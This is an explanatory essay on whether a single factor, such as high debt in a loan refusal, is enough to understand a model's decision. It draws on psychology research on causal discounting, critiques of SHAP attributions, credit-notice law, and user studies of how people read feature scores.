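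The original loan model can behave like the first row or move towards the last, depending on income. The applicant earned £36,000, which added 0.6. At that income, high debt was enough for refusal even with an average credit history and an average number of recent applications. At £39,000, income would add 0.9, and no single problem would be enough, but any two would. Suppose each of the three problems affects 30% of applicants independently. When the friend of the first applicant learns about the debt, the chance of a short history returns to 0.30. For an applicant earning £39,000, who could receive the same letter, it falls only from 0.71 to 0.59, because that applicant must have had at least one problem besides the debt.

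### Do people discount too much?

Khemlani and Oppenheimer report that researchers have disagreed for decades about whether people discount causes too much, too little or about the right amount. The disagreement arose partly because many early studies used a single scale with a person's character at one end and the situation at the other, so giving one cause more credit meant giving the other less. According to a 1998 review by McClure, many of the effects disappeared when researchers removed this problem.

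The other difficulty is that no single amount of explaining away is right, as the table shows. Morris and Larrick, whose analysis Khemlani and Oppenheimer summarise, argued that the right amount depends on how common each cause is, how reliably it produces the effect, whether the causes go together, and how many there are. The same drop in confidence could therefore be an error for one person and sound reasoning for another with different beliefs. According to Cruz and colleagues' summary of the evidence, people often explain away less than the situation implies. They suggest that people may assume the causes strengthen each other, or may find the change in probability too small to matter.

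All of this is about whether a cause was present, but an applicant usually knows about a short credit history and wonders whether it affected the decision. Shaklee and Fischhoff separated the two questions in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*. They wrote descriptions of 24 everyday events, each with two possible reasons. In one, Susan gives $25 to a cancer research fund. Someone close to her recently died of cancer, and she often gives to charity. In their first experiment, 165 people estimated the probability that a reason had contributed to the event.

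Adding a second reason as a mere possibility barely changed estimates for the first, by an average of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating that one reason had definitely contributed lowered estimates for the other by an average of 0.12, with a drop in 44 of 48 comparisons. A refusal letter is much the same, since the applicant knows about both the debt and the short credit history, and the letter confirms only the debt. Because the drop was fairly small, these readers would have become less sure that credit history counted, without ruling it out.

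Shaklee and Fischhoff proposed that people search for causes until they have enough to account for the event, then ignore or dismiss the rest. They called this the principle of minimal causation, and it fits people's preference for simple explanations. They also noted that doubting a second cause could be sensible. If Susan had given out of both grief and generosity, she might have given more than $25, so a modest gift suggests that she had only one of these motives.

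To check, they asked another 53 people to judge 15 of the same events, with instructions that stressed accuracy. This time each person estimated both reasons, learned that one had definitely contributed, and then estimated the other again. People lowered their estimate 38% of the time, raised it 33% of the time and left it unchanged 29% of the time. The average drop was only 0.01, although individual changes in either direction averaged nearly 0.3. The events were the same, so if their sizes had justified the earlier discounting, it should have persisted. More probably, people discount when they aren't thinking hard. But the new experiment changed both the instructions and the format, so we can't tell which helped.

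For the loan score, this discounting would be wrong, because the short credit history lowered the score by 0.9 whether or not anyone had confirmed the effect of debt. Shaklee and Fischhoff also worried about the order in which people hear of causes. If people stop looking once one cause is confirmed, which causes they never examine may depend on chance, and the cause they stopped at may later turn out to be a mistake.

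### Predicting from a single cause

The applicant may care more about what will happen once the debt is gone than about why the lender refused. That question runs from cause to effect, and people seem to handle it differently from one that runs from effect to cause. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman compared the two directions in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning*. They asked 265 mental health practitioners about a patient. Some judged how likely she was to be lethargic, given that she had depression. A day later they judged it again, assuming she had no other possible cause of lethargy. Their second answers should have been lower, because other conditions also make people lethargic, but the average barely changed, from 6.9 to 6.8 on a ten-point scale.

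The remaining practitioners reasoned from lethargy to depression. Their average went from 5.9 to 6.7 when the researchers ruled out other causes, which is the right direction. Two experiments with students, one about goals and actions and the other about how causes pass properties on, gave the same pattern on a 100-point scale:

| | Other causes possible | Other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect, 75 students | 59 | 59 |
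| Diagnosing the cause, same experiment | 55 | 83 |
| Predicting the effect, 63 students | 75 | 76 |
| Diagnosing the cause, same experiment | 69 | 94 |

Fernbach and colleagues think that people predict an effect by imagining how the cause they have in mind would produce it, but diagnose an effect by comparing that cause with other possible causes. An applicant might therefore think of several reasons when asking "why did they refuse me?" but forget most of them when asking "what if I pay off the debt?"

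The experiments did not test that second case. Participants predicted an effect from a cause, and the causes they neglected would have made the effect more likely, so their predictions were too low. The applicant is predicting what happens after removing a cause. If the same neglect occurs there, the applicant will underestimate the chance of another refusal. Fernbach and colleagues also accept that some participants may have thought the question was about lethargy due to depression alone. They think this unlikely, but if it happened, those participants' low predictions would reflect how they understood the question rather than neglect of other causes.

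### The most visible cause

One factor can also dominate when an explanation leaves nothing out. In the 1970s the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Susan Fiske seated observers around two people having a conversation. Everyone heard the same words, but some faced one speaker, some faced the other, and some could see both equally well. Observers tended to credit the speaker they faced with more influence over the conversation, while those who saw both equally well gave them roughly equal credit.

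In a chart of the loan applicant's four factors, debt has the longest bar and probably the top position. It deserves some of the extra attention this brings, since it lowered the score most. The seating experiment suggests that prominence could also make debt seem more influential than the figures justify. The experiment doesn't suggest that readers would give the other factors no weight, and judging people in a conversation is quite different from reading numbers off a chart.

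### When a formula chooses the factor

Much of what listeners infer from a named cause depends on someone having chosen it for them. Hilton (1991) presents causal explanation as a form of conversation, shaped by conversational constraints as well as comparisons with what might have happened instead. A cooperative speaker who knew that credit history had counted heavily would normally mention it, so a listener can take its omission as evidence that it didn't.

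How strongly an omission suggests that a factor didn't matter depends on how likely the speaker would have been to mention it if it had. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a 50% chance that credit history counted heavily in a loan decision. The loan officer mentions only debt, but would have mentioned credit history nine times out of ten if it had counted heavily, and never if it hadn't. The chance that it counted heavily falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or 9%. Now suppose the explanation comes from software that always displays only the top factor. If that factor is debt, the software omits credit history whether or not it counted heavily. The applicant learns only that credit history counted less than debt, so it could still have lowered the score by 0.9 when debt lowered it by 1.2.

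An attribution method's ranking can also differ from a person's choice. In Kirfel and colleagues' scenario, suppose both balls get past their blockers. If both are necessary for the outcome, SHAP gives 0.72 to the unlikely ball and 0.12 to the likely one, and most people would also name the unlikely ball. If either is sufficient, SHAP gives each ball 0.08, while about two-thirds of people name the likely ball. Software that reports only one factor would have to break this tie arbitrarily, for example by the order of the columns in the data, and a listener could easily mistake the result for a meaningful choice.

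With the additive loan model, the ranking shows even less about how the factors combine. Debt scores −1.2 and ranks first for both the applicant who earns £36,000 and the one who earns £39,000, even though only the second applicant's refusal required another problem besides debt.

It's hard to see how readers would know to treat these outputs as calculations. The letter comes from a lender, is written in ordinary language, and answers a question that people normally ask each other. It seldom mentions the ranking method or the limit on the number of factors, which a person set before anyone looked at this applicant. A company that presents a calculation as a considered answer bears much of the responsibility when people misread it, even if nobody meant to mislead them.

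These experiments don't establish how far people extend these conventions to software, because Ben was a person who had watched the balls roll. Repeating the experiment with a formula in his place, and telling participants so, would show whether they still draw conclusions about the unmentioned cause.

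## When is one factor enough to understand a model's decision?

Single-factor reasoning is sound when it gives the same answer as the whole model to the reader's question. A broker who wants to guess which of two clients a lender will prefer may need only their debts. But a refusal letter that names only high debt can mislead an applicant who wants to know how to get approved, because debt can matter a great deal to the decision even if reducing it wouldn't change the outcome.

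### Take the best

Psychologists have made a serious case for deciding on one factor. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, described a rule called "take the best" for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more people. Someone using the rule ranks the factors by validity. A factor's validity is how often it gives the right answer when it favours one option over the other. Having a football team in the top league, for example, has a validity of 87%. The user starts with the most valid factor. If only one city has it, they choose that city and ignore everything else. If the factor doesn't separate the cities, they move on to the next. (Someone who has heard of only one of the cities simply picks that one.)

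*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applied the rule to homelessness in US cities, where rent control was the most valid of six factors. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago didn't, so the rule correctly ranks Los Angeles higher. It also wrongly ranks New York above Chicago. Across 20 problems, from house prices to rainfall, the rule used fewer than a third of the factors on average, but it predicted new cases better than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing many factors. Regression must estimate a weight for every factor, and with little data some estimates are poor.

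That advantage doesn't carry over to model explanations. In the city problems, both methods were estimating facts about the world from limited data. A reader of an explanation wants to know what a fixed formula does, and applying the whole formula always gives the right answer, so reasoning from one factor can be as accurate but never more accurate.

The most important factor on which two options differ always decides between them if each factor's weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. Suppose three yes-or-no factors have weights of 4, 2 and 1. An option with only the top factor scores 4, and one with both of the others scores 3, so the top factor always wins. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the two smaller factors add up to 5 and outweigh it. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a proof by Martignon and Hoffrage that, under this condition, take the best, which uses only the first factor that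 differs, does exactly as well as a weighted sum with the factors in the same order. Four of the 20 problems met the condition.

Debt alone is not enough to understand the loan model's decision. It moved the applicant's score by 1.2, while the other three factors together moved it by 2.2. Another applicant could have the same debt and income, but a long credit history that adds 0.9 and a lack of recent applications that adds 0.7. Anyone who judged this applicant by debt alone would expect a refusal, but the total is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = +1.5, an approval score of 82%.

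Even so, one factor agrees with the full sum more often than the weight condition suggests. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* fitted linear models to 51 datasets on subjects from medicine to sport. When every factor was reduced to yes or no, an average of 17% of the models met the condition, and in 32 datasets fewer than 1% did. In the median dataset, the most heavily weighted factor that separated two options still favored the same option as the full sum in 96% of pairs. When factors kept their numerical values, the figure was 85%.

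One reason a single factor can be enough is that many comparisons are lopsided. If one option is at least as good on every factor and better on some, any factor that separates the two gives the right answer. A weaker condition is often enough. Şimşek's example is two piles of US coins, one with 6 one-dollar, 4 fifty-cent and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other with 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but counting down from the most valuable coin, the first is always ahead, by 6 to 3, then 10 to 8, then 12 to 9, so someone who knew only the order of the coins' values could tell which pile was worth more. Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer (2022), in *Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics*, report that in half of the 51 datasets, more than 90% of comparisons met either the weight condition or one of these two.

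These results should partly reassure the broker. Wang and colleagues add that take the best does relatively well when factors differ widely in quality or overlap in what they measure. When factors are close in quality, it tends to do worse than a rule that checks factors until two favour the same option. The loan model's factors are fairly close in size, so the broker might do better to look for a second factor that agrees with debt.

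These studies are less reassuring for the refused loan applicant. Many of the pairs in their datasets were easy to separate, but an applicant near a lender's threshold is a close case, where small factors can decide the outcome. The studies also tested only whether one factor picks the right option, not what happens when someone changes that factor. If everything except debt were average, the applicant would score 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which correctly predicts a refusal, but bringing their actual debt down to the average still wouldn't have got them the loan.

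With enough practice, people can learn whether one factor is enough. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants played bank consultants and used six factors to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Participants' choices came to fit the take-the-best rule more often in the group where it was right about 90% of the time, and less often in the group where a weighted sum was right about 90% of the time. A refused applicant usually sees only one decision, so they don't get this practice.

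### Same scores, different rules

The loan model adds up its factors, but when factors interact, even someone who reads every score can be misled. Suppose one lender refuses only applicants who have both high debt and a short credit history (an AND rule), while another refuses anyone who has either (an OR rule). Both lenders would refuse an applicant with both problems.

SHAP's scores are called Shapley values. To calculate them here, count a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0, start from an applicant with neither problem, and average over the two orders of adding the problems:

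| Order of adding the problems | AND: debt adds | AND: history adds | OR: debt adds | OR: history adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, then history | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| History, then debt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two explanations are identical. But if the applicant pays off the debt and reapplies, the AND lender approves the loan and the OR lender refuses it again. The applicant can't tell from the scores which lender they are dealing with.

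Changing SHAP's starting point changes the scores, but they still don't identify the rule on their own. If SHAP starts from the average applicant, and 30% of applicants have each problem independently, both factors get 0.455 under the AND rule and 0.245 under the OR rule. The scores differ because the AND lender refuses 9% of applicants and the OR lender refuses 51%, so a refusal from the AND lender is further from the average output. A reader would need to know the refusal rates to work out the rule from the scores.

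*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values give readers little information about models that don't add their factors, even when the factors are independent. One of its examples is a model that multiplies independent factors, each with an average of zero. If any factor is unknown, the expected output is zero, so a factor gets credit only when all the others are already known. As a result, every factor gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value.

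### Necessary and sufficient factors

A factor is necessary if the output would change without it, and sufficient if the output would stay the same with it, whatever the other factors were. For the applicant with both problems, high debt is necessary but not sufficient at the AND lender, and sufficient but not necessary at the OR lender. An applicant deciding what to fix needs to know which factors are necessary, while the broker, or anyone else predicting decisions for other people with high debt, needs to know whether high debt is sufficient.

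Few factors in a real model are perfectly necessary or sufficient, so Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both as probabilities over a chosen set of cases. For a factor c and an output y:

- Probability of sufficiency = P(output is y | c is present)
- Probability of necessity = P(c is present | output is y)

If 30% of applicants have each problem independently, high debt has a sufficiency of 0.3 and a necessity of 1 at the AND lender. At the OR lender, it has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0.3/0.51, or about 0.59. These figures describe all applicants, so they don't show whether fixing one problem would change the decision for a particular person. About 59% of the applicants refused by the OR lender have high debt, but those who also have the other problem would still be refused if they fixed only the debt.

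Watson and colleagues also prove that a Shapley value is the average amount by which a factor raises the sufficiency of a random set of other factors. Debt raises sufficiency at the AND lender only when credit history is already in the set, and at the OR lender only when it isn't, but the two averages are equal. Watson and colleagues prefer to give people the smallest sets of factors that reach a chosen level of sufficiency. The AND lender's explanation would then be one set, "high debt and short history", while the OR lender's would be two, "high debt" and "short history". Searching through sets takes far more computing than scoring single factors, and Watson and colleagues say their method is practical only for a moderate number of factors.

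Shapley values can also rank factors in the wrong order. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some models and cases, a factor irrelevant to the prediction gets a higher exact score than a relevant one, and that a relevant factor can get zero. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives a two-factor example in which SHAP ranks credit above gender for a person called Alice, although the paper's criterion requires the opposite. The paper attributes this to overdetermination, which also occurs at the OR lender when an applicant has both problems and either would have been enough.

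### What "without it" means

A test of necessity also depends on what replaces the factor. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, all simulate removing factors, but in different ways. Some replace the factor with a neutral value such as zero, some average the output over a range of values for the factor, and some train a new model without it.

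Whether high debt was necessary for the loan refusal depends on the debt level it is compared with. With an average debt of £10,000, the applicant is still refused, so high debt was not necessary by that comparison. With no debt, the total rises to 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.6 = +0.5, or 62%, and the lender approves, so high debt was necessary by that comparison. An applicant who can pay off the whole debt should use the comparison with no debt, and one who can pay off only half should use the comparison with average debt.

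Debt isn't strictly sufficient either, because in an additive model with no limit on income, a high enough income would outweigh any debt. Watson and colleagues' probabilities are more useful here, because an applicant can learn from them that nearly everyone with a debt like theirs gets refused.

### Factors that share or swap credit

Lenders often collect several measures of much the same thing. Suppose the loan model also used monthly repayments, which rise and fall with debt, and split debt's old weight evenly between the two, giving each −0.6. Every applicant's score would stay the same, but a short credit history, at −0.9, would now be the top factor. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) warns that this can hide discrimination. If a model includes factors that depend on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, the explanation can assign them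 some of that attribute's importance, which lowers its rank.

Related factors can also change rank from one model to another. The lender could have fitted a model that put all the weight on debt, or another that put it all on repayments, and both would predict about equally well. Chance details of the data might decide which model the lender gets. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a version of this for two closely related factors that have equal effects and play the same role in the data. For any model that ranks one factor higher, another with the same error ranks them in the opposite order. The ranking becomes stable only when the factors' real effects differ by enough.

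Even for one fixed model, there are two reasonable ways to divide credit among the factors. An interventional Shapley value measures how the output would change if we changed one factor and left the others alone. In the model that uses repayments and ignores debt, repayments therefore get −1.2 and debt gets zero. A conditional Shapley value measures how learning one factor changes the output we should expect. If debt and repayments are perfectly correlated, learning either tells us as much as learning both, so each gets −0.6. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only when factors are independent, and they want anyone who publishes Shapley values to say which version they used.

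A zero for debt correctly describes this formula, but it would be bad advice. Someone who pays off a debt also stops making the repayments, so in practice the applicant can't change one without the other. Some combinations of factors can't occur. When *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* adds a failed credit check to gender and credit, the combinations include good credit with a failed check, for which the model has no output. The standard Shapley calculation then gives no result for either of the two people in the example.

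The sign of a factor's score can also mislead. Suppose a model predicts diabetes from blood sugar and from whether the patient has just eaten. Eating raises blood sugar in healthy people too, so a good model subtracts the effect of the meal. The meal then gets a negative score, as if eating protected people from diabetes. Statisticians call such a factor a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from another factor. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives a diabetes example with this pattern, in which conventional Shapley values link high values of one factor to a lower chance of the disease. The model is right to use the factor, but someone who saw only that score could easily draw a dangerous conclusion.

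### Highlighted watermarks

For images, attribution methods usually produce a map that highlights the pixels with the highest scores. In a 2019 case, one such method highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Researchers concluded that the model had learned to recognise the watermark instead of the horse, and many people took this as proof that attribution methods can expose a model's shortcuts.

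Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether the highlighting depends on what a model has learned. They trained models to tell cats from dogs using three versions of a set of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first version, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

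The models with the useful clue learned to rely on it. Their AUROC, the chance of rating a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 on similar pictures. It fell to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The other models showed no such drop.

The maps barely reflected this difference. However the model had been trained, all five attribution methods gave the watermark area about twice the importance of an average pixel when a watermark was present, and about average importance when it wasn't. The presence of a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in the area's score, while whether the model had learned from useful or useless watermarks explained only 2–3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use any information about the model, produced similar maps.

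In another test, the researchers reversed the colour encoding so that bright pixels had low values instead of high ones. The pictures didn't change, and the models performed about as well as before. But two of the methods now gave watermarked areas less importance instead of more, and a third did so for most of the models. Those methods seem to respond partly to the size of the pixel values.

The study is strong evidence against reading a highlighted watermark as proof of a shortcut, because the map would have looked much the same if the model had not learned one. It is weaker evidence that the maps were unfaithful. The AUROC of models trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had one, so the watermark was affecting some of their outputs, and a faithful map might well highlight it. Clark and colleagues also tested only one common type of image model,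 with each method on its default settings. They did not measure how much importance the cats and dogs themselves received, so the watermark may not always have been the top factor.

A reader looking for a single reason would still tend to settle on the watermark, because it stands out in both the picture and the map. To test that explanation, the reader would need to compare the map with one from a model that had no reason to use the watermark, or remove the watermark and see whether the output changes, since looking at more of the map wouldn't help much.

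### Why explanations stay short

One factor is often not enough, but applicants may struggle to use the whole list of factors because people have limited attention. In experiments on choosing between options, people who tried to weigh eight attributes instead of four were slow and made many mistakes. Martens and colleagues count excessive detail among the causes of bad explanations. Their example is a refused applicant who receives the top 100 factors from SHAP, when an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

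There is also a principled argument for omitting some factors. Some philosophers hold that an explanation always answers a comparison, such as why this happened and not that. Watson and colleagues apply this to credit, where an applicant probably cares more about why their score fell below the threshold than about why it has its exact value. An explanation can leave out factors that make no difference to that comparison. On this view, a short explanation may answer the applicant's question better than a long one.

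The argument supports selecting factors, but not reporting only the one with the highest score. An explanation of the refused loan could list the two pairs of factors that would reverse the decision if changed together: debt and credit history, or debt and recent applications. It would still be short, and the applicant would learn from it that reducing the debt to the average is not enough on its own.

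### What the law requires

US law also favours short explanations. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to send refusal notices, which make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants against discrimination, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. As of August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official guidance on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, set no fixed number of reasons but advised that giving more than four was unlikely to help the applicant.

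The guidance doesn't justify a letter that names only debt. The refused applicant had three unfavourable factors, so a lender could list them all without exceeding four reasons. The reasons must also accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. Lenders must give the true reason, such as the age of a car, even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. But the guidance doesn't require them to explain how the factors combined, so the AND lender and the OR lender could send identical letters.

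Some lenders automatically refuse anyone who has been bankrupt or is under age, and the guidance requires them to disclose that specific factor. Either one is enough for refusal, so a reader who treats it as the whole reason for the decision is right. But the reader could be wrong to expect approval once the factor no longer applies, because the lender may never have assessed the rest of the application and might refuse it on other grounds.

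An applicant may also receive a separate list, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries is one of them. These factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, and the CFPB says that disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for a refusal. Someone who reads only the first item on each list could find two different "main reasons" that are both accurate.

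European Union law doesn't specify how many factors an explanation must include. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people in this position have a right under EU data protection law to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because people couldn't readily understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

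Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter but rely on the same list of systems as Article 86.

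Neither the ruling nor the Act settles whether one factor is enough. A lender might try to satisfy the Court by telling the refused applicant what income would have got them the loan, without mentioning any of the three factors that counted against them.

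## How many factors do people use when they read a model's explanation?

A reader who sees all four of the loan applicant's scores might add them up, stop at the largest, or ignore them and go by the applicant's details. Experiments on alien diseases and rolling balls can't show which of these a reader would do. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to find out in *CoAX*. They listened to 20 people reasoning aloud, wrote a small computer model of each strategy they heard, and checked which one best matched the answers of 335 other people. With signed scores, people added up most of the factors, but with unsigned scores they used a mixture of strategies, some of which drew on only two or three factors.

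### What 20 students said aloud

Everyone in the study had to predict a model's output. One model sorted wines by quality, another sorted people by income, and a third sorted land by forest type. Each used five factors. For wine, they were vinegar taint, sulphur dioxide, pH, sulphates and alcohol. The outputs had neutral names such as "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on their existing beliefs about good wine.

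Some participants saw signed scores, drawn as red and blue bars that showed how far each factor pushed the output towards one type or the other. Others saw what the researchers called feature importance, which kept the scores of factors that supported the model's output and set the rest to zero. This hid more than an ordinary unsigned score does. For the refused loan, it would show debt, credit history and recent applications but nothing for income, so a reader couldn't tell whether income had helped the applicant or made no difference.

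The 20 people who reasoned aloud were students at one university. In each session they made ten predictions and saw the right answer after each. Without an explanation, they learned which factors seemed to matter and used those few for every case. One decided that vinegar taint was related to the output and ignored the other factors.

Students who saw unsigned scores reasoned in three ways. Some found the factors with the highest scores in the current case, remembered an earlier case with similar values on those factors, and gave the same answer. Others worked out from experience which way each factor pushed, put the missing signs back on the scores, and added them up. One thought high sulphates pointed to Type 2 but chose Type 1 because the other scores outweighed sulphates. A few looked for patterns in the scores alone, such as "Type 1 if vinegar taint matters more than alcohol". This is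 a poor method because a factor can matter a lot both when its value is very high and when it is very low.

All the students who saw signed scores added them, though rarely exactly. They often used only the longest bars and turned to the shorter ones when the total looked close to zero. One counted the bars on each side. Another chose Type 1 because alcohol had a very large red bar. Although this looks like single-factor reasoning, the shortcut works whenever the longest bar is on the same side as the total, which a reader who can see all five bars can quickly check.

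### Inferring a strategy from someone's answers

The researchers could not ask hundreds of people to explain every prediction, so they inferred each person's strategy from the answers. Most of their models assume that people predict by recalling similar cases. Each remembered case gets a weight:

weight = e^(−αd) × t^(−0.5)

Here d is the distance between the new case and the remembered one, t is the time since the person saw it, and α sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A case four times as old as another counts half as much, and the person forgets cases that are too old. The chance of answering "Type 1" is the Type 1 cases' share of the total weight. If someone remembers one Type 1 wine with a weight of 0.6 and one Type 2 wine with a weight of 0.2, that chance is 75%.

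The strategies differ in which factors they use to calculate the distance. One uses the few factors that have best separated the two types so far, and these change little from case to case. Another uses the few factors with the highest scores on the current case. The strategy that relies on score patterns compares the factors' scores and ignores their values.

A person who adds up the factors' scores turns the total into a probability using the formula σ(ζ × total), where σ converts log-odds to a probability and ζ is how strongly the person responds to the total. The loan applicant's four scores add up to −2.2, so someone with a ζ of 1 would predict approval 10% of the time, and someone with a ζ of 0.5 would do so 25% of the time. If the scores have no signs, the person first recalls similar cases to work out each factor's direction.

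For each set of 18 predictions, the researchers found the settings that made each strategy fit best, including the number of factors (one to four). They then chose the strategy that fit best after a penalty for extra settings. Random guessing was one of the candidate strategies.

The chosen models fitted people's answers fairly well. When people saw unsigned scores, the chosen models gave a person's answers a typical probability of about 68%, compared with 55% for the best of three standard machine-learning models and 50% for a coin toss. With signed scores, the chosen models reached 73% and the best standard model 65%. But after a penalty for extra settings, two of the three standard models fitted the signed-score answers better than the chosen models did. Eighteen two-way answers are also little evidence for inferring both a strategy and a number of factors, and the method can only find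 strategies that the 20 students had already described.

### What 335 people did

The online participants practised on ten cases and then made 36 predictions without feedback, half with the explanation on show and half without, and later repeated the whole procedure. When signed scores were on show, adding up was the only strategy that the fitting found, apart from guessing. With unsigned scores, the results were mixed. The ranges below cover the three datasets, and the numbers of factors are averages for each strategy:

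| Strategy | Share using it with unsigned scores on show | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the scores | 37–39% | 3.8 |
| Using the same few factors for every case | 22–35% | 2.9 |
| Matching cases on the highest-scoring factors | 18–37% | 2.3 |
| Looking for patterns in the scores alone | 3–7% | 2.8 |

People who used the same few factors for every case were ignoring the explanation, since they could have done the same without it. Random guessing was the best fit for 14% of participants.

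The average of 2.3 factors is this study's closest measure of single-factor reasoning. It suggests that people who followed the highlighted factors usually looked at more than one, but Rawshan and colleagues do not report how many used exactly one. The average would still be about 2.3 if 35% had used one factor, 25% two, 20% three and 20% four.

The figure of 3.8 probably understates how many factors people added. Since four was the maximum, the unrounded average of 3.75 means that at least three-quarters of the fits were at the maximum, and some of those people may have used all five factors. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 1.07, but numbers between one and four that average 3.75 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.83. Either the limits or the standard deviation must mean something other than what the paper indicates, so the averages are best treated as rough.

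The screening could have affected the numbers too. The researchers excluded another 165 people, a third of those who started, for failing questions about how to read the display. One of these questions asked people to select the two most important factors, which may have taught those who passed to look for two.

Accuracy depended heavily on the signs:

| What people saw | Income | Forest | Wine |
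|---|---|---|---|
| Signed scores, on show | 86% | 95% | 84% |
| Unsigned scores, on show | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Signed scores in practice, then hidden | 80% | 57% | 67% |
| Unsigned scores in practice, then hidden | 74% | 59% | 69% |
| No explanation at any point | 68% | 58% | 61% |

Signed scores clearly beat unsigned ones for forest and wine, while the gap for income could have been due to chance. The bars point towards the answer, and anyone who adds them correctly gets the explanation's prediction, so the high figures in the top row don't show that people understood the models. When the researchers hid the bars, between 32% and 65% of people kept adding up scores from memory, and the rest went back to using the same few factors for every case. For forest, accuracy fell from 95% to 57%, about the same as people who had never seen an explanation.

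The paper's summary of these results is more positive, saying that people who had practised with either type of score did significantly better once the scores were hidden than people who had never seen any. Its detailed comparisons support this in only one of six cases, unsigned scores for wine.

People who added up unsigned scores were more accurate than those who used the other strategies. But when the researchers simulated people with different settings, accuracy showed no consistent trend with the number of factors used. The advantage of adding may therefore come from getting the directions and relative sizes right rather than from using more factors. That would fit Şimşek's finding that the most heavily weighted factor on which two options differ usually favours the same option as the full sum.

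### Weights, rules and changing one factor

In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the same researchers, Rawshan, Wang and Lim, studied explanations that cover every case at once. One group got a table of weights to multiply by a case's values and add up. A second got a decision tree, a chart of questions about one factor at a time that leads to an output. A third got a mixture. The cases were wines and mushrooms with six factors each. After listening to 24 students, the researchers tested 340 people online and excluded another 300 who had failed the comprehension questions.

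The students rarely used every weight. One dismissed the contributions of pH and sulphur dioxide as too small to matter. Another looked mainly at a mushroom's height, its width and the constant in the formula. Others skipped the multiplication and judged by whether the factors they remembered as important were high or low.

Online, half of the explanations were simpler, with three weights instead of six or a tree two levels deep instead of three. Simplifying them had no significant effect on accuracy. People given six weights may have used only about three of them, or the additional weights may have been too small to matter.

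In the researchers' model of how people use weights, people answer faster and more reliably when the factors agree. The strength of the evidence is the size of the total score divided by the sum of the sizes of the individual scores. For the loan applicant (leaving out the baseline), all four scores give 2.2/3.4, or 0.65. Debt and income alone give 0.6/1.8, or 0.33, because they conflict. Debt alone gives 1.2/1.2, or 1, which is the maximum, and any other single factor would give the same result. In this model, a person who looks at only one factor sees no conflict and so decides quickly. The formula is an assumption rather than a finding, but it offers a plausible reason why single-factor reasoning can feel so clear.

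When the researchers penalized their simulated users more for taking time, the users looked at fewer factors and became less accurate. Time pressure also made them put less effort into the decision, so the simulation doesn't show that looking at fewer factors caused the errors.

Neither type of explanation was better overall. For mushrooms, people predicted the output correctly 79% of the time with the tree in view and 66% with the weights. For wine, once the explanation was hidden, people who had learned from the weights were correct 72% of the time, compared with 64% for those who had learned from the tree. Hiding the tree reduced accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. People seem to remember a few important weights more easily than a chain of questions and thresholds.

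Participants then had to find a change that would flip the model's output, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. Someone with the weights can work out how much a chosen factor must change by dividing the gap to the threshold by that factor's weight. The loan applicant is 1.7 below the threshold, and each £1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.1, so the debt has to fall by just over £17,000. This task was much harder. For wine, people succeeded 44% of the time after learning from weights and 27% after learning from trees. For mushrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly.

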